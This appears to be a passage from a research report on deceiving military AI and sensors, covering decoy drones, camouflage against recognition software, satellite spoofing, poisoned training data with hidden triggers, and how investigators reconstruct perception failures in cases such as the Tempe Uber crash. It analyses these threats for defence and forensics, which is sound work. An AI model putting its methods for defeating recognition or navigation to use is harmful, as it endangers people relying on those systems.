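The most useful comparison would be between attackers' levels of knowledge, using the same vehicle and route. If white-box attacks reduced performance much more than hidden-box attacks, a captured weapon or stolen model would be very useful to an enemy. If the difference were as small as in RAND's classifier test, keeping the weights secret would offer little protection. DARPA would have to test all the levels in the same experiment, because the red team's tools improve between experiments.

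The organisers could also use the exercises to test whether an intrusion is worth the time and money it takes. They could compare how well a printed pattern works when it is designed from stolen weights and when it is designed without inside knowledge. Comparing attacks on training data with attacks on live sensor data would help an army decide which data to guard first.

The exercises are less certain to compare remote access with hardware access. DARPA allows every method of access and says it will vary the red team's access to the defenders' equipment, but it does not promise, in the call for bids or its answers to bidders, a run in which the team can take apart a captured drone. The two exercises also cannot isolate the benefit of extra sensors, because the ground vehicle differs from the drone in much more than its sensors.

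The number of runs also matters. If a drone completed six of ten missions under one attack and four of ten under another, the difference could easily be due to chance.

### DARPA's premise and later evidence

The premise was reasonable in March 2025. The Pentagon's testers had broken into real weapons, and the University of Texas team had used false satellite signals to make a drone descend, but neither had attacked a recognition model. RAND had tested its patterns outdoors and found only a weak effect at short range.

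In a later experiment, Xie and colleagues used an umbrella to crash commercial drones in flight without access to the drones' software. This went beyond a laboratory demonstration but fell short of DARPA's standard, which calls for conditions that closely match those a deployed system would face. The drones were consumer models that started about two metres away, and no enemy was trying to protect them. Battlefield deception since 2025 has taken place in realistic conditions, but no one there repeats the same mission without the deception to measure its effect.

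RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), commissioned by the British Foreign Office, takes the threat more seriously than RAND's 2022 study. It uses five scenarios to examine how attacks on military AI could affect relations between states, and concludes that such attacks may favour the attacker. The scenarios do not measure how often an attack would succeed, so they do not overturn the earlier findings about patterns and distance.

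RAND also warns that governments may be unable to tell an ordinary AI malfunction from a deliberate attack, and could respond to an enemy action that never happened. It recommends a review after every significant incident to establish the cause.

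## What has been observed in war

Most public evidence of deception in war concerns drones and air defences that people operate. Autonomous weapons have appeared only recently and in small numbers, so the evidence is more informative about sensors and operators than about recognition models.

The evidence also varies in quality. An event is documented if there is physical evidence for it, or if someone admits it against their own interest. It is claimed if the only evidence is the word of people who gain from being believed. A conclusion is inferred if it follows from other facts but nobody has reported observing it.

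### Decoy drones over Ukraine

Russia sends unarmed decoy drones into Ukraine among its armed Shaheds, long-range drones of Iranian design that fly to a target and explode. The Associated Press' *Operation False Target* dates the plan to late 2022, citing an unnamed person familiar with Russian drone production. The same person said the Alabuga factory east of Moscow was making about 40 decoys and 10 armed drones a day in November 2024.

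The two best-known decoys are the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya. According to *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026), both carry a Luneburg lens, which gives them a radar signature close to that of an armed Shahed. The lens is a ball that bends radar waves more strongly towards its centre. It focuses an incoming wave on the far side, where a metal surface reflects it back towards the radar, so a small drone returns a large echo.

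Decoy drones have deceived Ukrainian radar crews. Yurii Ihnat, a spokesman for the Ukrainian Air Force, told the Associated Press that crews see only a point with a speed, a direction and an altitude, and cannot identify the object in flight. A Ukrainian gunner who had shot down about a dozen drones found that one contained rags and foam. Crews know that many of the drones are decoys, but they fire because any of them could be carrying explosives. An automatic gun that relied on the same three measurements would probably fire too, although this is an inference.

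It is much harder to establish whether decoys help armed drones get through. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) counts 54,538 launches in 2025 and puts the share of decoys in the last three months of the year at about 40 per cent. Ihnat gave the same share in Ukrinform's *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones*. Mass attacks usually include a higher proportion of decoys, yet armed drones generally get through least often in them. On the night of 26 December, Russia launched 519 drones, about 300 of them armed, and 25 hits were recorded. In some smaller attacks, with 100 to 200 drones, 70 to 80 per cent of the armed ones got through.

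Decoys could still be useful despite these figures. Defenders have more time to respond when drones fly deep into Ukraine, and Russia usually combines its largest drone attacks with missiles. Anokhin thinks the drones in these attacks serve mainly to exhaust the air defences so that the much more expensive missiles can get through. If so, decoys would raise the missiles' hit rate. Measuring this effect would require comparing similar missile attacks with and without decoys, and nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

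Hit rates have not followed the share of decoys over time either. In the months before November 2024, decoys rose to more than half of all launches, and fewer than 6 per cent of drones hit a discernible target. In October 2025, decoys were about 42 per cent of launches, and Anokhin's hit rate was 18.7 per cent. The two sources may define a hit differently, and Anokhin also credits shorter flights, better antennas and live cameras for the improvement. By May 2026 the estimated share of decoys was 30 to 40 per cent, according to Militarnyi's *OSINT* (2026).

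Maurin puts the price of a Russian decoy below $10,000, and that of a Western interceptor missile at several hundred thousand to several million dollars. A $500,000 missile costs at least 50 times as much as the decoy it destroys. But Ukraine has the Sting, an interceptor drone that costs $2,500, a quarter of the price of a $10,000 decoy. Enough cheap interceptors can eliminate Russia's financial advantage.

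Maurin argues that decoys should also target the software that classifies objects, but calls their effect on that software "my proposal, not an observed result". A classifier trained on confirmed decoys could learn to reject them, after which each decoy would only waste some of the opponent's attention or computing capacity. Maurin founded a company that develops decoys, which makes this caution more credible.

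Maurin did observe a human reaction to a fake radio call. In the call, made at Pokrovsk in January 2025, Maurin asked for help and pretended to be in a trench that Russian troops might already hold. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers coming out of a bunker to check.

Ukraine also uses decoys on the ground. Snake Island Institute's *Defense Tech Monthly* (2025) describes Russian footage of a strike drone hitting a fake M777 howitzer, but it is unclear whether a person or software chose the target. Some newer decoys have smoke launchers that imitate firing and a solar-powered heater in the barrel to deceive thermal cameras. In September 2025, the institute considered fully automatic recognition of decoys not yet achievable.

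### Stripes, tyres and plastic sheeting

Photographs that appeared in mid-2026 show Russian military trucks painted with black and white stripes. RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* links the stripes to Ukrainian drone strikes on supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front. Ukraine uses the American Hornet drone for some of these strikes. Reportedly, the Hornet's software can flag possible targets, and the drone can complete the attack by itself once an operator selects one.

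Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy expects the stripes to impair automatic recognition if the drone's training pictures contain nothing like them. Todd Humphreys, one of the researchers behind the White Sands spoofing test, agrees, but adds that developers could retrain the software on thousands of pictures of striped trucks, and that Russia could then change the pattern. A truck with swirls instead of stripes has already appeared.

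Other experts disagree. UNIAN's *Камуфляж "под зебру" может обмануть украинские дроны* cites Ukrainian analysts who point out that navies painted such patterns on ships in the First World War to mislead optical rangefinders, and that machine vision works differently. The publication Defense Express, quoted in Lrytas' *Kariniai sunkvežimiai virsta „zebrais“* (2026), objects that people still choose the targets, and that an operator with a thermal camera might not notice the paint.

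The comparison with ships is a weak objection, because a pattern can confuse a detector by being unfamiliar. Unoptimised patterns badly impaired Woo and Lee's detector, but had little effect on the ones that Shrestha and colleagues tested. The objection about human operators is stronger, because an operator watching the video can still select a striped truck that the software misses. The paint could matter more if one operator supervises several drones and relies on the software to point out targets.

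Nobody has published a measured effect of the stripes. Lrytas reports that an open-source monitoring group identified 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026, but this total can't show whether the stripes work without separate figures for striped and plain trucks. A fair test would compare the two on the same roads, against the same type of drone. Brave1, the Ukrainian defence innovation programme, told RFE/RL that Ukraine continually adapts to new camouflage, but would not discuss details.

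Photographs from 2023 show that Russia has also placed tyres on the wings of parked aircraft. In 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising an aircraft covered in this way. The claim carries some weight because an American official had little reason to overstate how well a Russian tactic works. But it concerns computer vision models in general, and is not evidence that any missile missed an aircraft because of the tyres.

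Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* describes how defenders in Zaporizhzhia propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the image recognition of drones that choose their own aim point. Sheeting can break up a tank's outline and cover the surfaces that a detector has learned to associate with it. Unlike the stripes, it does not have to deceive an operator, because these drones fly without a radio link.

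The sheeting and its purpose are documented, but there is no public count of the drones it has misled. The drone that killed three people in July 2026 hit a wall on its approach, so the fact that it didn't reach a tank is not evidence that sheeting works. The city's defences also include about 390 kilometres of anti-drone netting, which stops drones regardless of what their software recognises. Even if damage to petrol stations clearly fell, it would be unclear which measure had caused the fall.

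### Jamming and spoofing in Ukraine

The clearest measured effect of a signal attack comes from artillery. In May 2024 the Washington Post, citing confidential Ukrainian assessments, reported that Russian jamming had reduced the share of American Excalibur shells that hit their targets to below 10 per cent over a period of months, and that Ukraine had stopped using them. The shells use satellite navigation to steer to coordinates that people have entered, so this result concerns navigation alone.

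Published figures rarely separate drones that were jammed from drones that were shot down. UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones* gives official figures for 22 to 28 November 2026, when Ukraine shot down or jammed nearly 1,600 of more than 1,900 drones. That total also includes decoys, so a decoy that drew fire counts as a defensive success even though it was meant to draw fire. In Anokhin's monthly figures, hits and interceptions add up exactly to launches, so a drone that went off course and crashed in a field must be counted as one or the other, presumably as an interception.

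Russia's spending on countermeasures is indirect evidence that jamming works. Anokhin reports that newer Shaheds carry arrays of 16 antenna elements, which in theory can suppress up to 15 separate jammers. Russia would have little reason to fit such antennas if jamming had no effect, though this too is an inference.

Spoofing is harder to document, because a drone that receives a false position may just fly to the wrong place. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, wrote in 2023 that the country was deploying a system called Pokrova that can replace satellite-navigation signals with false ones. The Institute for Science and International Security's *May 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* (2025) counts drones reported as "lost" separately from those that reportedly returned to Russia or Belarus. An armed drone that turns back may be following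 a false position, but its motion sensors could also have drifted after jamming. Ukraine's use of spoofing therefore rests on an official claim, and its success against any particular drone is mostly inferred.

Designers have responded by making drones depend less on radio. Both sides now steer some drones through optical fibre instead of radio, which prevents jamming of the operator's link, and The War Zone's *New Russian Drone Made Completely Of Chinese Components* reports ranges of up to 50 kilometres. Stored pictures of the terrain can also replace satellite navigation. Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă* says investigators found such pictures in a Russian drone, which could match them to its camera image to stay on course.

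Onboard recognition removes the need for a link to the pilot in the last part of the flight. Charter 97's *NYT* summarises a January 2026 report about Ukrainian drones that resist electronic interference and can attack without human intervention in the final stage. Antena 3 notes that drone pilots have become priority targets, so besides resisting jamming, an army gains by needing fewer pilots near the front.

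A drone without a satellite receiver is immune to false satellite signals but relies more on its camera. Smoke, snow or a destroyed landmark could then disrupt its navigation, and a disguise such as the sheeting in Zaporizhzhia could affect its choice of target. Removing the receiver to prevent signal attacks may therefore make scene attacks more useful, though no published combat data measure this.

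### The disputed capture of an RQ-170

In December 2011, Iran displayed a largely intact RQ-170 Sentinel, a secret American reconnaissance drone. The capture is documented, but the Iranian and American governments disagree about how it happened.

Iran said its forces had taken control of the aircraft electronically. An unnamed Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor that they first jammed its communications, which made it switch to autopilot. According to the engineer, they then sent it false satellite positions, so that it landed in Iran while its navigation system placed it at its home base. The engineer said the drone's underside was damaged because the altitudes of the real base and the landing site differed by a few metres.

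NATO's command in Afghanistan said that operators had lost control of an unarmed drone during a mission over the west of the country. American officials blamed a malfunction and rejected Iran's account.

The drone came down without breaking up, which fits a deceived autopilot but can also happen when an aircraft has a fault. Shepard and colleagues found that steering a drone by spoofing is much harder than making it crash. The engineer's version avoids part of this difficulty, because the autopilot does the flying and the attacker only has to shift the apparent position of the base. But the shift would have been hundreds of kilometres, and a comparison with the drone's motion sensors should have exposed it. If the receiver used encrypted military signals, Iran would also have had to work with recordings of genuine signals.

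Iran's claim of spoofing and the United States' claim of a malfunction both remain unconfirmed, because neither country has published flight data that would settle the matter. Iran had reason to exaggerate its skill, and the United States had reason to deny a weakness.

### Intercepted video and a breached update server

The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2009 that militants in Iraq had intercepted live video from American Predator drones. They used software such as SkyGrabber, which cost about $26 and was made for capturing satellite downloads. American forces had found recorded drone video on a captured militant's laptop in 2008. The interception is well documented because there was physical evidence and American officials admitted a weakness in their system.

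The method worked because the video link was unencrypted, so anyone with suitable equipment could receive it. The officials found no evidence that the militants had taken control of a drone or interfered with its flight, and receiving a video signal does not let anyone send commands. But the video could have helped people on the ground learn where a drone's camera was pointed.

A later intrusion came closer to the drones' own software. A group of Russian developers makes "1001", a program that adapts civilian DJI drones for military use. The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones* reports that the developers admitted hackers had breached the servers that deliver the program. The hackers displayed false messages on the terminals that service centres use to install it, then disabled the system. The developers say that about 200,000 drones had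 received the program.

The developers disclosed the breach although they had every reason to hide it, so this report treats it as documented. It treats their assurance that the hackers left the program intact only as a claim, because they need customers to keep trusting the program. They did advise operators to disconnect their terminals. The program does not recognise targets, but it removes flight limits and improves resistance to satellite spoofing, so a malicious version could in principle have made drones easier to deceive.

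Ukraine has reported attacks on Delta, a system that combines data from drones, satellites and other sensors into a shared picture of the battlefield. Officials said they stopped a 2022 campaign while the hackers were still preparing it, and that its malware was meant to steal information. An intruder who could change the data might show many units the same false target at once, but there is no public evidence that anyone has done this.

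### What armies learn from captured drones

Both sides take captured drones apart, and this is the best-documented use of hardware access in the war. *WAR & SANCTIONS* (Defence Intelligence of Ukraine, 2025) lists the components of a new Russian reconnaissance and decoy drone, all of them Chinese. *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts* (Institute for Science and International Security) identifies Western components using open-source information on recovered Lancets. The Snake Island Institute describes a captured Gerbera with two cameras for spotting interceptor drones, a finding that could help Ukraine change its tactics.

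A list of a weapon's parts can show where its electronics were bought and that it shares a weakness with other weapons, but not what its software recognises. According to Tom's Hardware, Ukrainian investigators have linked the Jetson Orin, the computer family used in several of the hardware experiments described earlier, to four Russian weapon families: the V2U loitering munition, an upgraded Shahed, the S-71M cruise missile and the Molniya drone. A flaw in the board could affect all four, even if their recognition models differ.

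Investigators could read the target classes in the captured Zaporizhzhia drones because the computers were unencrypted. Knowing those classes is enough to decide what to disguise, but no source shows that the sheeting was a response to this discovery. No army is publicly known to have calculated an adversarial pattern from captured weights.

Russian troops also reuse Ukrainian drones that jamming has brought down. Russians say that some of these drones carry malware that burns out USB ports during reprogramming and can reveal the new operators' location, according to dev.ua's *Russians complained that captured Ukrainian FPV drones contain computer viruses*. Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* adds that such malware could stop Russian engineers from studying captured drones to develop countermeasures.

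The evidence for the malware is weak. iHLS bases its account on a Reddit video purportedly filmed by Russian soldiers, and no examiner appears to have published the malicious code. Several outlets reported the Russian complaints, but this does not independently confirm them. Software that blocks reprogramming would be easy to write. Burning out a port would probably also require a modified circuit, because the drone would have to send damaging voltage into the connected computer. Even a false rumour would help Ukraine if it made Russian soldiers afraid to connect captured drones to their computers.

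These reports are plausible but unverified. In an unusual reversal of hardware-access attacks, the owner reportedly prepares the weapon to attack whoever captures it.

### Why successful deception is hard to find

An army that can deceive an enemy weapon has good reason to keep the method secret, because publicity would help the enemy fix the weakness. The deceived side may not know what happened. A drone that dives into an empty field could have followed a false position, misidentified an object or suffered an ordinary fault, and its explosion may destroy the evidence. In the American security tests described earlier, operators mistook a deliberate reboot for a normal crash.

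The reports that the two sides publish can make disguises look more or less successful than they are. Suppose an army tries 100 disguises and 20 of them work, a true success rate of 20 per cent. If one in twenty successes and half the failures become public, outsiders learn of one success and 40 failures, an apparent success rate of about 2 per cent. If instead half the successes and one in twenty failures become public, perhaps because the army wants to show how many enemy drones it has wasted, outsiders learn of ten successes and four failures, an apparent rate of about 71 per cent.

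Officials also choose which physical evidence to show. After the July 2026 strike in Zaporizhzhia, Ukrainian officials let reporters examine debris from two other drones of the same kind, according to Antena 3. The drone in the fatal strike had exploded, while some others had landed intact, so this choice isn't a sign of dishonesty. But the independent confirmation of the computer's make applies directly only to the other drones.

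Failed drones are also overrepresented among those captured. A drone that resists jamming and reaches its target usually destroys itself, while one that loses its way may land in good condition. Examiners may therefore underestimate how well the enemy's newest equipment resists interference.

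## How investigators reconstruct a perception failure

After a weapon strikes the wrong object, investigators work backwards to the first step that went wrong. They secure the wreckage and its memory, copy the data, align the clocks, and compare the software and weights with a trusted copy. They then replay the recorded input, change one factor at a time, and finally inspect the hardware. The order matters because a step taken too early can destroy evidence needed for another.

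What investigators can establish depends on the evidence they have access to. An army that examines its own weapon can usually obtain the recognition model, the training data and the manufacturer's help. An army that recovers an enemy weapon may have the hardware but not the training data, and an outside body may have only photographs of the damage. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, apply the terms for attackers' knowledge to investigators. They argue that access limits both what investigators can collect and how confident they can be in their conclusions. They illustrate the scheme with an invented case about a financial assistant.

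### Securing and copying the evidence

Bomb-disposal specialists have to make a crashed weapon safe before anyone can examine it. Investigators then photograph the parts where they lie and start a chain of custody, a record of who has held each part and when. Without that record, investigators can't rule out that someone altered a file or opened a casing after the crash.

Investigators start with the evidence that will disappear soonest. In a drone, that is the working memory, which holds the current image, the tracker's state and the model weights in use. It loses its contents soon after the power fails, usually before anyone reaches the wreck.

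Stored files last longer, provided the computer stays off. Starting it writes new logs, may install updates and can overwrite deleted files. Investigators therefore read the storage chip directly and make a bit-for-bit copy, which includes the space where deleted files may survive. They compute a digital fingerprint of the copy, lock the original away and work on duplicates with the same fingerprint. For serious Tesla crashes, safety engineer Philip Koopman similarly advises keeping everyone away from the car's computer and putting its memory card under chain of custody, according to Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025).

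Some drones hold no data for investigators to copy. *Organizational and Socio-Technical Challenges in UAV Incidents* (Grispos, Doctor and colleagues, 2026) reports a discussion with 14 American drone specialists from government and industry. Participants said that many $50 drones record no flight data, that operators often throw drones away, and that people who handle a recovered drone destroy the fingerprints on it. Drones built from open designs and 3D-printed parts leave no purchase history to trace.

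The discussion began with terrorism in the United States, and it gives no figures because the researchers worked from handwritten notes. Evidence is unlikely to survive better on a battlefield, where soldiers may carry off a wreck for its parts.

### Aligning clocks and comparing files

Each sensor and log may use its own clock, and a small difference between clocks can look like an attack. At Scaleout's 20 metres per second, a drone covers 10 metres in half a second. If the satellite receiver's log is half a second behind the camera's, the drone's positions in the two logs will appear to differ by 10 metres, as if somebody had spoofed the receiver.

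To align the camera's clock with the motion sensor's, investigators look for an event that both devices recorded, such as the jolt of launch. If the motion sensor recorded the jolt at 12.40 seconds and the camera image shakes at 12.65, they subtract 0.25 seconds from the camera's times. They use a second shared event late in the flight to check whether one clock runs fast. If the difference has grown to 0.31 seconds by then, they spread the extra 0.06 seconds over the flight.

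Next, investigators compare the fingerprints of the program and weights with those of a trusted copy. This copy should come from the manufacturer's archive rather than the ground station, which an intruder may have reached. If the weights differ, a single change among three million suggests a flipped bit, while changes throughout the file suggest a different training run.

A match shows that the stored file is the one the manufacturer approved, but it does not rule out a hidden trigger from the training data. Investigators also find it hard to prove which version was running at the time if the supplier can update the model without notice. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list this among the field's unsolved problems.

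### Replaying the recorded input

In a replay, investigators run the recorded sensor data through the same program and weights. Suppose a drone mistook a bus for a missile launcher. If the error recurs, its cause lies in the data, the program or the weights. If the software now labels the bus correctly, the cause was something the recording doesn't contain, such as a temporary memory fault.

Investigators need to replay a failure more than once, because the same input can produce different results. Processors that work in parallel may add up the same numbers in a different order each time, and rounding then changes the confidence score very slightly. If the detection threshold is 0.50, a change from 0.5002 to 0.4999 is enough to lose a detection. Other errors depend on timing, for instance when a busy processor handles a frame late. If such an error appears in one replay out of 20 on average,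 there is a 60 per cent chance that it won't appear in any of ten replays. Investigators need 59 replays for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

### Changing one factor at a time

A replay can show that an error recurs without showing what causes it, so investigators change one thing and run the replay again. *ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) automates this for self-driving cars. It rebuilds an accident in a simulator from the recorded positions of the car and the objects around it. It changes or removes objects until the accident no longer happens, then puts them back and changes the car's settings instead.

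In one study's main example, a car stopped in the middle of a roundabout for no obvious reason. When the study's program removed a red truck ahead, the car drove on. From that angle the truck looked a little like a red traffic light, and the network that predicts whether to brake returned a probability of about 0.2, above the software's braking threshold of 0.1. Raising the threshold to 0.5 also prevented the stop, but raising the maximum speed did not.

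The truck was harmless, so an object that triggers an error isn't evidence of an attack. The accident in the example had no single cause, since removing the truck and raising the threshold each prevented it. A change that prevents the accident isn't always a good repair, because a car with the higher threshold might miss a real red light.

The search can be long. Apollo, Baidu's driving software, has more than 1,100 settings. If each replay took a minute, testing one change to each setting would take about 18 hours, and testing every pair would take 420 days. Feng and colleagues shorten the search by comparing the messages between parts of the software in two runs, one with the accident and one without. They then test only the settings of the first part whose messages differ. They evaluated the method on 144 accidents of 12 types.

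Simulation is better for finding bad settings than for finding attacks. A simulator generates its own images, so a printed pattern would be missing unless somebody had noticed it and added it. To test a suspected pattern, investigators have to edit the recorded frames, for example by covering the pattern with background. The edited recording is valid only until the weapon would have acted differently. If the software now steers left where it originally steered right, the remaining frames show a path the weapon would not have flown.

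Hardware inspection comes last because it can damage the parts. Investigators X-ray the circuit board before opening anything and compare it with an unused board from the same batch, looking for broken seals, fresh solder and extra components. They can also run the same files and recorded input on both boards. An error that occurs only on the recovered board suggests that its hardware is the cause.

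### What traces each cause leaves

The table lists the traces to expect from each cause. These expectations are based on how the attacks work, not on solved cases.

| Cause | Recorded sensor data | Replay with the weapon's own files | Files and hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene attack | Pattern, disguise or decoy in the frames | Error recurs | Match the trusted copy |
| Signal attack | One sensor contradicts the others | Error recurs, because the recording contains the false reading | Match |
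| Network attack on files | Normal | Error recurs, but not with the trusted copy | Altered files or odd log entries, often in several units |
| Poisoned training data | Trigger object in the frames | Error recurs, even with the trusted copy | Match, and the whole fleet has the flaw |
| Tampering | Normal | Error recurs, but not on an untouched unit | One unit differs and may have marks |
| Passing memory fault | Normal | Error does not recur | Match |
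| Ordinary model error | No hostile object | Error recurs | Match |

A scene attack can leave the same traces as an ordinary model error, because no log records whether somebody placed an object to deceive. Investigators can still test a suspicious pattern by scrambling it, keeping its size and colours, and pasting it back into the frames. If only the original arrangement causes the error, somebody probably designed it. If the scrambled version also causes the error, the pattern may have covered too much of the vehicle. The result may be unclear, since random patches caused most of the loss in Woo and Lee's experiment.

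A hidden trigger could pass the same test as a computed pattern. To tell them apart, investigators can run the frames through a model trained on entirely different data, which the trigger should not affect. A computed pattern might still have some effect on that model, but many patterns don't transfer, so if the frames have no effect, the cause could still be either one.

A sensor that contradicts the others may be broken, in which case it will often give wrong readings on a test bench too. False satellite signals tend to reach other receivers in the area, so logs from nearby drones can help confirm spoofing. Altered files in many units could come from an intruder or from a faulty official update, which should appear in the manufacturer's release records.

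Errors that don't recur are the hardest to explain. A stray bit flip and a deliberate electromagnetic pulse can both corrupt the working memory and leave no trace once the power is off. If an intruder sent the tracker a false message, replaying the camera images won't reproduce the error either. A log of internal messages would reveal the false message, because it would contain a detection that the detector doesn't produce in the replay.

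### Tempe, 2018

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, obtained the recorded data and a playback of the sensor readings from Uber. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* shows how the software's classification of the pedestrian changed.

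| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
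| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers hadn't accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't tell that she was crossing the road.

The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, too late for the car to stop in time within the software's braking limits. Deceleration could increase by at most 5 metres per second squared each second, up to a maximum of 7 metres per second squared, so full braking would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach. Uber had also programmed the car to wait one second before responding, to avoid braking hard at false alarms. After that second, the car sounded a warning and planned a gradual slowdown.

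Radar and lidar both detected the woman more than five seconds before impact, and the main failure was in how the software processed their readings. RAND's statement that two of the three sensor systems failed to detect her correctly therefore needs some qualification.

NTSB investigators also examined the recorders that Volvo had built into the car, and the speeds and movements matched Uber's data. The Volvo recorders didn't store the classifications, so the history of those depends on data that Uber supplied. The woman appears in the video only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the site at the same time of night could see considerably better than the video suggests.

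Uber then ran the recorded sensor data through the September 2018 version of its software. By Uber's account, this version recognised the pedestrian at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before it. Because the sensor data were the same, the improvement came from the new software. But Uber had changed several things at once, so the test cannot show which change caused it.

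Volvo simulated its own emergency braking, which had been off because Uber's software was driving. The simulated car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

The evidence fits an ordinary error. The car reported no sensor faults, the object was real, and the mistakes followed from rules in software that Uber's other Volvo test cars also used.

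### The Benavides case

On 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged drove through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles per hour. The car killed Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured her boyfriend. In *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, Thadani and Siddiqui describe how the most important recording, a "collision snapshot" that included what the car's cameras had detected, went missing. The car sent the snapshot to Tesla's servers and, after an automatic confirmation, marked its own copy for deletion.

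Two months later, a police investigator took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician said the data was corrupted. The technician later swore that the Autopilot computer had stayed off, but Tesla withdrew this statement after finding evidence against it. Alan Moore, an expert for the victims' side, testified that switching that computer on could have started a software update and put the snapshot at risk.

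In 2024 a hacker known as greentheonly examined, for the victims' lawyers, a forensic copy of the computer's memory. Within minutes, the hacker found data marked for deletion and proof that Tesla had received the snapshot. According to Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025), Moore also recovered the file's name, its checksum (a kind of fingerprint) and its location on the server. These details let the lawyers demand specific server logs. The logs recorded the upload at 18:16 Pacific time (21:16 in Florida), two minutes after the crash.

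Accounts differ on what happened to Tesla's copy. Thadani and Siddiqui cite testimony that someone at the company had probably deleted it from the central database, while Electrek reports that Tesla eventually produced the untouched file. Electrek also accuses Tesla of hiding the data on purpose. The judge did not find enough evidence of intent, but ordered Tesla to reimburse the victims' side for the cost of retrieving the data.

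The recovered data showed that the car had detected a vehicle about 52 metres ahead and a pedestrian at about 35 metres, or roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds away at that speed. It still planned a path through the parked truck that the couple were standing beside. Its map marked the area as restricted for automatic steering, and the log contained no warning to take over.

Both sides used the recording at trial. Tesla argued that an attentive driver would have had time to react, while the victims' lawyers argued that the car should have warned the driver.

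In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and liable for $243 million. The judge refused to overturn the verdict (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla's appeal was still under way in November (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

### The Tornado over Kuwait

In March 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

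The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry. Investigators had the aircraft's accident recorder, the wreckage, British and US witness statements, and information from the US Army's own investigation. They found that the Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were broad, covering missiles from all over the world, and that the Tornado's flight profile met them as it began its descent. If the Patriot crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

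An answer from the Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) system would also have prevented the shot. IFF sends a coded reply when friendly forces query it by radio. The battery's encrypted query worked, but the Tornado did not answer. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used.

Investigators explained the missing answer largely by elimination. The system had passed a check before take-off, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight. The investigators ruled out external damage and concluded that the navigator had not switched the system off. They judged a power failure most likely, because some power failures might produce no warning in the cockpit. This conclusion is weaker than one based on finding the broken part, and the investigators recommended further research into how the system fails.

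The crew made the decision to fire, but the inquiry also lists the battery's "autonomous" operation as a contributing factor. In the inquiry, the word means that the battery lacked its own data link to headquarters. The equipment was still on its way from the United States.

The Defense Science Board (2005) reviewed this incident and two others involving Patriots and friendly aircraft, and often found too little data to establish the exact causes. The encrypted IFF had performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many exercises. The coalition flew 41,000 sorties among about 60 Patriot units, so the board estimated that the Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If one observation in a million led to a mistaken shot, two million observations would produce two accidents on average without any enemy action. Neither public summary mentions enemy interference with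 the IFF, but the board's full report is secret.

### What explanation tools add

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that most affected a network's answer. One common method uses the gradient, which attackers also use to compute a pattern, to highlight the pixels with the largest effect on the score. Another method covers one part of the image at a time and measures how far the score drops.

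Such a map can save investigators time. If the drone mistook a bus for a missile launcher and the map highlights a sheet on the bus's roof, they know to cover the sheet first in the next replay. But a harmless red truck could stand out just as clearly as a hostile pattern. The map is also calculated from the numbers that reached the network, so investigators can't tell from it whether a false signal produced them. Some maps don't reliably describe the network either. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues showed that some widely used methods gave nearly the same map after the network's trained weights had been replaced with random numbers.

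A saliency map would have helped little in the three cases above. In Tempe, it might have shown which lidar points suggested a bicycle, but the rule that discarded the woman's earlier positions was ordinary program code. In the Benavides case, the investigators' main problem was obtaining the recording. The Patriot applied programmed criteria that engineers could look up. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also point out that explanation methods are generally designed to describe a model's behaviour, and rarely to preserve evidence or reconstruct a particular incident.

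Investigators who have the model's weights can also examine the network's internal activity. If the same internal values jump whenever a blue square appears, the model may contain a hidden trigger. A language model's written explanation is weaker evidence because it may not match what the model does, as Burbano and colleagues' robot-car test showed.

### Recorders and locked processors

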